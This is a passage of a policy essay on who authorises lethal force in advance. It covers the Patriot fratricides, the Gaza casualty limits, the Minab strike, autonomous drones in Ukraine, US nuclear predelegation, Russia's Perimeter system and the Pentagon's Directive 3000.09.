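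After this, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley says there was no missile, only a false track caused by interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the reported missile, the interceptor found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

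Central Command's summary describes the order differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is personal, not an official finding, but he led the Army's research into the causes. The standby arrangement was supposed to add a human decision, but if Hawley is right, the officer who made that decision had the authority to fire and used it without realising.

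Neither account shows how likely such errors were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of the targets they fired at were friendly. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a system that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong a large share of the times it fires, so a commander who approves its settings needs to know both figures.

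Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could confuse one kind of target with another, but software upgrades did not fully fix this and training did not warn crews about it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley traces the failure to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years before the war, which makes it a failure of advance permission even where a person pressed the button.

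The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from Air Force controllers. The controllers had a better view of the airspace, but Hawley notes that there is often no time to ask them when a ballistic missile is on its way. The restriction effectively removed Patriot from the war, and it was never tested because no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board instead recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then judging an emergency in a minute.

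Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, but that those are also the conditions in which current AI is most fragile and operators trust it too much. The Tornado case fits this argument because the battery's isolation made the crew depend on Patriot's classification and removed the information that might have corrected it.

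*Machines Under Command* argues that weapons statuses bring accountability with them. Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18, although Hawley says the Army's board had recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the batteries. That officer had not set the classification criteria or the training. A status makes it clear who chose it, but that person may not have made the decision that went wrong.

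### Limits on civilian deaths in Gaza

An army can also decide in advance how much civilian harm to accept, even when a person approves every strike. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war in Gaza the army had set limits on civilian deaths according to the target's rank. Officers could approve a strike on a junior Hamas fighter that they expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army had on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. A system called Lavender had marked many of the junior fighters as possible targets, and one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike.

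The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

A New York Times investigation published in December 2024 supported part of the account. It found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, far more than they could usually approve in earlier wars in Gaza. From November, the army halved the limit for some low-ranking targets. In a few cases, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but maintained that its forces acted lawfully. There is good evidence that the army set numerical limits in advance,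 but it is less clear how far officers relied on them instead of judging each strike.

Whether such limits are defensible depends partly on how officers use them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for a strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. A limit used this way determines who can approve a strike, and the officer must still judge whether each attack is worth the harm. But if officers treat everything below the limit as already approved, the limit replaces that judgement. Killing a junior fighter may bring very little military advantage, so no limit fixed for a whole rank could make 15 civilian deaths proportionate in every case.

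### The school in Minab

Officers expected the harm in Gaza when they approved a strike, but in Iran, American forces may have approved one based on outdated information. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

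Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The strike is not known to have been autonomous. Maven helps people find and choose targets, and it reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

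If the officials are right about the intelligence, the permission was out of date. It relied on an earlier judgement that the site was a military target, and the facts had since changed. A person may well have approved the strike on the day, but that approval would have added little if they saw only the old information. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests that rechecking every site would have been hard.

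Outdated information can excuse a commander. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, a court judges people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack according to the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the people who approved the strike received the reported warnings, or could easily have found out that the building was a school, the rule would give them little protection. If a warning reached one office but not the people approving targets, the fault may lie with whoever organised the system.

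### Drones that finish an attack without contact

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that drones depend on, so a drone often loses contact with its pilot shortly before it reaches the target. Developers have responded with software that guides the drone through the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle or position on the video while the link still works, and the drone follows that image by itself. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study for the think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

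Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it used to attack Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 lost their signal and used AI to continue along a pre-planned route. Their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached their assigned targets.

In both cases people chose the target before the link failed, so the drones come close to what American policy calls semi-autonomous. Work's principles would allow them, since he argues that once a person has decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it without supervision. Radar-seeking missiles have long worked this way, and ChinaTalk points out that no one supervises them after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. In a drone's last few hundred metres, little can change if the target is a tank, but a soldier could still surrender.

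A drone that searches for its own target needs much broader permission. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself using AI. This claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not show how often Russia uses the drone that way.

The United States once declined to give a weapon permission in advance. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and attack whatever matched its library of targets. LOCAAS passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that a larger search area or a longer mission would raise the risk of unintended attacks. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. In Ukraine,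 where jamming is routine, armies have a strong reason to field weapons that can attack without such a link.

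## Has the use of nuclear weapons ever been authorised in advance?

From 1956, American presidents secretly gave senior officers authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice known as predelegation. The country had almost no early warning, and a surprise attack could kill the president or cut off Washington. Ukraine put guidance software in its drones for a similar reason, because the link to the person in charge might fail when it was most needed. The American permissions went to officers rather than machines, but those officers had to act on conditions that others had written years before. The Soviet Union later built a system in which sensors checked some of the conditions.

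### Eisenhower's instructions

In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack. He expected such a commander to use every available weapon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that in April he authorised air defence forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and in late 1959 approved orders for individual commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven commanders held such authority between the 1950s and the mid-1970s.

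One of the orders survives, with many deletions, as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It applies only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. The orders had barely changed by 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, listed the situations this order covered in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*.

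| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
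| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had most freedom where nuclear weapons would explode high in the air or far out at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using them was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. In the fourth situation, commanders could use nuclear weapons even if the enemy had not. Burr (2001), a historian at the National Security Archive, points out that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with non-nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

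Predelegation worked in the opposite way to Leys's 72-hour timer. A commander's permission began when he lost contact with the president and ended when contact was restored. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a commander who had tried every means of communication without success could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Part of the procedure is still secret, so he may have had to make other checks.

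Communication lines can also fail for ordinary reasons. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with both the air defence headquarters in Colorado and the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, and put its bomber crews on alert. A motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado through which all the supposedly separate lines ran.

### The fears Eisenhower recorded

Eisenhower saw many of the dangers and went through the drafts himself. The State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* describes a session in September 1958 that lasted about an hour and a half. One draft gave a submerged submarine trying to enter an American harbour as an example of an attack that could justify nuclear weapons. Eisenhower rejected the example because the navy had other ways to deal with a submarine. He also would not accept a paragraph on retaliation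 until it specified how a commander would authenticate the report of an attack, and he brought up Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news.

That December Eisenhower worried that a small attack might set off an enormous response. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would decide, after an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. Eisenhower mentioned the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937 without starting a war, and spoke of an "infinite variety of conditions". His officials replied that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases. This is the harbour captain's difficulty on a much larger scale, and more detailed instructions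 could only partly solve it.

Secrecy was meant to be another safeguard. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out anyway and restrict or expel American forces on their territory.

Officers may not have understood their authority as Eisenhower did. Feaver and Geers cite a 1957 remark by General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Bundy's summary includes no such situation. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said that in 1960 he met a major in South Korea who had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them into action. Ellsberg gave this account 17 years later, and Papers Past preserves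 a newspaper report of it, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. The account is evidence of what the major believed rather than of any written permission, but in a crisis his belief might have been enough for him to order an attack.

### What later presidents kept and withdrew

Eisenhower's staff showed Kennedy the authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Eleven days later, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force.

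During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy ordered American crews in Turkey not to fire their nuclear missiles without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. When an official assured him that the order had gone out, he asked for another one to be sent, according to the History News Network. Yet Feaver and Geers report that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had advance authority during the same crisis to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

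Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told colleagues in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide to launch. But the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that he recommended updated instructions on advance authorisation to President Johnson in March 1964, and Johnson approved them.

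Bundy told Johnson that these instructions, code-named Furtherance, authorised a strike on the Soviet Union in reply to a nuclear attack. A military document published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that the reply covered the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, meaning China and every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia. China would have been a target even if it had done nothing. The ordinary war plan already let a president spare China, so the instructions gave a commander acting without a president less choice than a living president had.

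Johnson's advisers did not propose a change until 14 October 1968. In the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), they recommend a reply against one country or the other, with the option of a limited strike, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy. The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, asks why nobody had made the change sooner, since the split between China and the Soviet Union had been plain for years. The permission had become outdated while it was kept in a safe, and it had no expiry date to force a review.

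Americans could not object to any of this because they did not know about it. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, spoke publicly about predelegation, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Johnson never corrected the record, though Bundy advised him to make a statement. Feaver and Geers write that presidents should publish their delegations of authority in the government's official journal, but never published these. The commanders' authority came from an elected president, so it has a much better claim to standing than a permission a machine infers for itself. But because the delegations were secret, the public could not exercise the veto that Benbaji's account of proper authority requires.

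Later presidents gradually withdrew the permissions. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal one ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defence lost his authority to use low-yield weapons against an attack. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had come to see that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made the permissions less necessary. Knight-Boyle concludes that predelegation has ended, but the policy is still largely classified. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it remained (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

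### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver and Geers call this the always-never dilemma, because many measures that help achieve one goal make the other harder to achieve.

Suppose, for example, that a weapon fires only if three independent checks all pass. If each check wrongly passes one time in 100 when there is no valid order, all three will wrongly pass only one time in a million. But if each check also wrongly fails one time in 20 when there is a valid order, the weapon will fail to fire about one time in seven.

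Coded locks, or permissive action links, help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorisation. They prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. According to Outrider's *The President's Sole Authority*, Kennedy was surprised at how many people could launch nuclear weapons, and he ordered the locks. The main papers on fitting them to weapons in NATO countries date from June 1962 onwards, as The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows. Submarine crews could technically still launch without outside codes until 1997.

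Predelegation conflicts with these locks. A commander who has lost contact with Washington can't wait for it to send a code, so he must already have everything he needs to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that he must therefore be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him, which means the system depends on his integrity.

Even when the codes stay with the president, they prove only that an order came through the proper channel from someone who had them. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card carrying his codes, and the FBI recovered it from a hospital bin. The codes also work for a president who is drunk or has misunderstood a warning. An order to destroy a city in a country that has attacked nobody would pass authentication as easily as an order to strike a missile base during a war.

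Lawfulness therefore needs a separate check. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) called for a review of how the military would assess whether a nuclear operation complied with the law of armed conflict. In 1958, Eisenhower demanded authentication of a different kind, proof that an attack had really happened, which no code on an outgoing order can supply.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union faced the same danger of losing its leaders and automated part of the response with a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system as "partially automatic" and reports that it went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich had worked on fixing its faults.

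Most of what is publicly known about how Perimeter worked comes from interviews. Yarynich gave the best-known account, outlined below, to the magazine *Wired* in 2009. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, repeats part of it.

1. The system lies semi-dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis.
2. Sensors that measure ground shocks, radiation and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
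3. If they detect any, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for some time, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that people with authority are alive and shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the crew goes ahead, it launches command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

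On this account, the machine only checks whether the conditions for firing have been met, and the crew holds the permission to fire. Perimeter therefore closely resembles Furtherance, except that sensors do some of the checking that American commanders had to do themselves. The crew is the last safeguard, but possibly a weak one, because people deep underground would know little beyond what the system reported. The officers on submarine B-59 had at least heard the explosions and could argue about what they meant.

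In other accounts, the last step needs no human action. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired Soviet missile general, told an American interviewer in 1992 that sensors could trigger the launch automatically. The wiki also describes a possible dead man's switch, which a leader would activate after a missile warning and which would launch unless someone stopped it. The public record does not settle which version the Soviet Union deployed, though Yarynich's account deserves more weight because he worked on the system. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports a 2018 interview in which Viktor Yesin, another retired general, said Russia had modernised Perimeter. That suggests the system still exists, but it does not show how much of it is automatic.

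### Would automatic retaliation make war less likely?

Supporters of a system like Perimeter argue that an enemy has much less to gain from striking first if killing the leadership won't prevent retaliation. The system might also make the leaders of the country that has it less quick to launch. A Soviet official named Surikov told an American interviewer, in a record published by the National Security Archive, that the Soviet posture favoured pre-emption because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. A leader who trusts Perimeter can switch it on and wait to see whether the missiles on the radar are real.

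The first benefit requires the enemy to know about the system, but the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The second benefit doesn't depend on the enemy knowing, and it seems to me the better argument. Britain has a less mechanical solution. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unopened when it is no longer needed. The public knows that the letters exist but not what is in them, so an enemy can't assume that Britain won't retaliate.

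The best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack, but a machine with permission to launch on the satellites' warning would have done so.

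Such a machine would do badly even with good sensors, because real attacks are certainly rarer than false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that false alarms occur once every ten years and real attacks once every thousand. About 99 alarms in 100 would then be false, even if the system never missed an attack. The Patriot batteries had the same problem in 2003.

Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would not have fired in 1983, even if it had been in service and switched on, because nothing had exploded. The incident is therefore a strong argument against automatic launch on warning but a weaker one against Perimeter, and it even supports waiting for proof. A false alarm in Perimeter would probably come from something more like the accident McNamara feared, a nuclear explosion near a command centre. Such an accident could both set off the sensors and cut the lines to the General Staff,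 so the two conditions are not independent checks.

A mistaken launch would also be final, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. By contrast, the American orders for the Atlantic told the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

A further objection to automatic retaliation would apply even if the sensors never failed. The threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, and once the attack has come, it has failed. Launching then might kill millions of civilians without saving anyone. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it could be right to intend retaliation in order to deter an attack, even where carrying it out would be wrong. A leader can still decide not to carry out the threat. Automatic retaliation makes the threat more credible by removing that choice, but the threat's legitimate purpose cannot by itself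 justify the launch.

### Rules on AI and nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and made a narrower statement, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of checking compliance, and does not include Russia, the country with Perimeter.

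In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. To become law, the draft still needed to pass both houses of Congress and receive the president's signature.

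The committee's wording covers the decision to launch but not necessarily the judgements that lead up to it. An American version of Yarynich's Perimeter might be lawful under that wording, because a crew would make the final decision and the software would determine only that an attack had happened and that the crew now had authority. The 2022 commitments are stricter because they also cover actions that inform the decision. Neither rule would prevent a president from signing another authorisation like Furtherance, which gave permission to human commanders.

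## Which rules now say who must approve an autonomous weapon?

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. For other weapons, the most detailed public rule on approval is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. It names the officials who must approve certain weapons and leaves commanders to decide whether to use them.

### Three officials, twice

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the American military begins formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the military fields the weapon, or makes it available for operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and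 sustainment.

Before development, the officials judge mostly a design and plans. They must verify that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. A working group drawn from the policy, legal, testing and military staffs advises the three officials. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces may sit on it, which excludes contractors.

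An approval does not expire, but the weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. A drone that they approved for attacking warships in open ocean would presumably need another review before it attacked trucks. The word "substantially" is harder to apply to software that engineers update every few weeks, because many small changes can add up to a substantial one without any of them requiring a review. The directive partly addresses this by requiring engineers to test later changes for damage to critical safety features.

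### Weapons that skip the review

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed craft, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft on operations, again only against materiel
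- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

The warship's missile defence fits the second exemption. The harbour captain's order is more doubtful, because a suicide boat is equipment but may have a person aboard, and every fishing boat does. The directive makes combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. A captain who used a missile defence against small craft might therefore need signatures from Washington, which would be hard to get within a few hours.

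The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on how people use them. Under the directive, missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area where they only hoped to find a ship, the missile would be selecting the target, even though its hardware and software were unchanged.

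### Waivers and what Congress learns

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior review, and other parts of the directive still require testing and legal review of the weapon.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how Congress has used the annual National Defense Authorization Act to monitor how the Pentagon uses the directive. The act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30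 days. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Congress may therefore be unable to object to a waiver until the weapon has been in use for a month.

The public has learned much less. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review by 2019, when the review was seven years old. At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official would not say whether any had. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was disclosing no more that autumn. Outsiders can't tell whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon, or whether nearly everything goes through under an exemption.

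### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those that do not go through the review, but it does not define the phrase. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that people must take part in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". An informed decision to deploy the weapon, like the captain's at noon, can meet this requirement.

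American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2018. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes their statement that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting, and that computers might do some jobs better than people. Vague wording is reasonable for a rule that covers both a missile defence at sea and a drone in a city, but an official who wants to approve a weapon can almost always call its level of human judgement appropriate. The more definite requirements limit officials more. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. The armed service that owns the weapon must certify their training.

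The same article criticises a phrase the Pentagon added in 2023. Before development, officials now check whether people can exercise judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The article objects that commanders may later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned. The directive addresses this by requiring combatant commanders to use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and by requiring a new review for a substantially different mission. These requirements depend on a commander noticing and reporting, in the middle of a war, that a mission is different.

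The article also criticises the directive, less convincingly, for defining an operator as "a person". It suggests that because a company can be a legal person, a company's AI system might one day activate a weapon, and a human would have activated only the AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects this reading, and it is hard to reconcile with the directive, under which operators are expected to undergo training and exercise human judgement. But the directive would be clearer if it said that a human being must activate the weapon.

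The directive also does not say who must approve the use of an autonomous weapon. Anyone who authorises it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive sets no minimum rank. Deveraux wants new guidance to fill this gap.

### A new version, due in September

The update ordered by the June 2026 presidential memorandum was due on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum aims to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

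Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his argument that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces or on civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and that the host might then close the bases. He also argued that an enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

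The case for revising the directive often is that AI changes much faster than the directive has. CSIS describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The review should keep the general rule from going out of date, which happened to the instructions to American nuclear commanders in the 1960s. It would not by itself reopen approvals officials have already given, because it covers the policy, not each weapon.

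### The Senate committee's text

Congress could put some of these requirements into law, where the Pentagon could not change them alone. Besides its ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 contains rules for autonomous weapons in general. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would write the existing senior review into law and require every such weapon to:

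- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end its operation
- include a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give the people controlling it enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules, which largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so its supporters evidently saw no conflict between using more of these weapons and regulating them.

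The records and the register would be the most useful additions. If a ship's battery shot down a private jet, an investigator could use the records to find out which measurements led the software to classify the jet as a missile. Near misses matter because wrong engagements are rare. If the army had kept such a register in 2003, crews could have reported the false missile tracks they ignored, and the army could have warned others before anyone fired.

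Supervision is a harder requirement to meet for a weapon that has lost contact. The draft seems to require that a weapon allow supervision, but not that someone supervise it at every moment. On that reading, a submarine might comply even if nobody could reach it to step in for two days. Enforcement may also be weak, because the Pentagon's testing office must ensure that the weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

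The House Armed Services Committee's draft has sections on updating the autonomous systems policy and reporting AI incidents, so both chambers have shown interest. Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December, and it is not yet known whether the Senate committee's rules will stay in it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the army or navy has over its own equipment and people, and that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

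The team's leaders set the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command working by 1 October. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its draft bill would permit such a command.

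The reported parts of the memo do not settle who may authorise the use of a weapon. The mission it describes is mostly to build, sustain and quickly adapt large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The line about delegation still matters because, although a defense secretary can pass on only powers he already holds, delegation could move existing authority to use force to a different officer without a vote. Joining procurement to operations also has a drawback. Under the directive, an organisation that wants a weapon has to persuade three officials outside it. Those officials will be a weaker check if their main source of information about how the weapons perform is the same command that buys them, writes the methods for using them and wants them in the field soon.

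### Approving a weapon and approving an attack

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty lets each state organise its own review, so procedures and standards vary widely. Weapons that learn in use are harder to review because they may behave differently a year after lawyers review them.

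The United States has not joined the Protocol and does not accept that Article 36 binds it as customary law, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists the three questions U.S. lawyers ask: whether the weapon's intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically bans.

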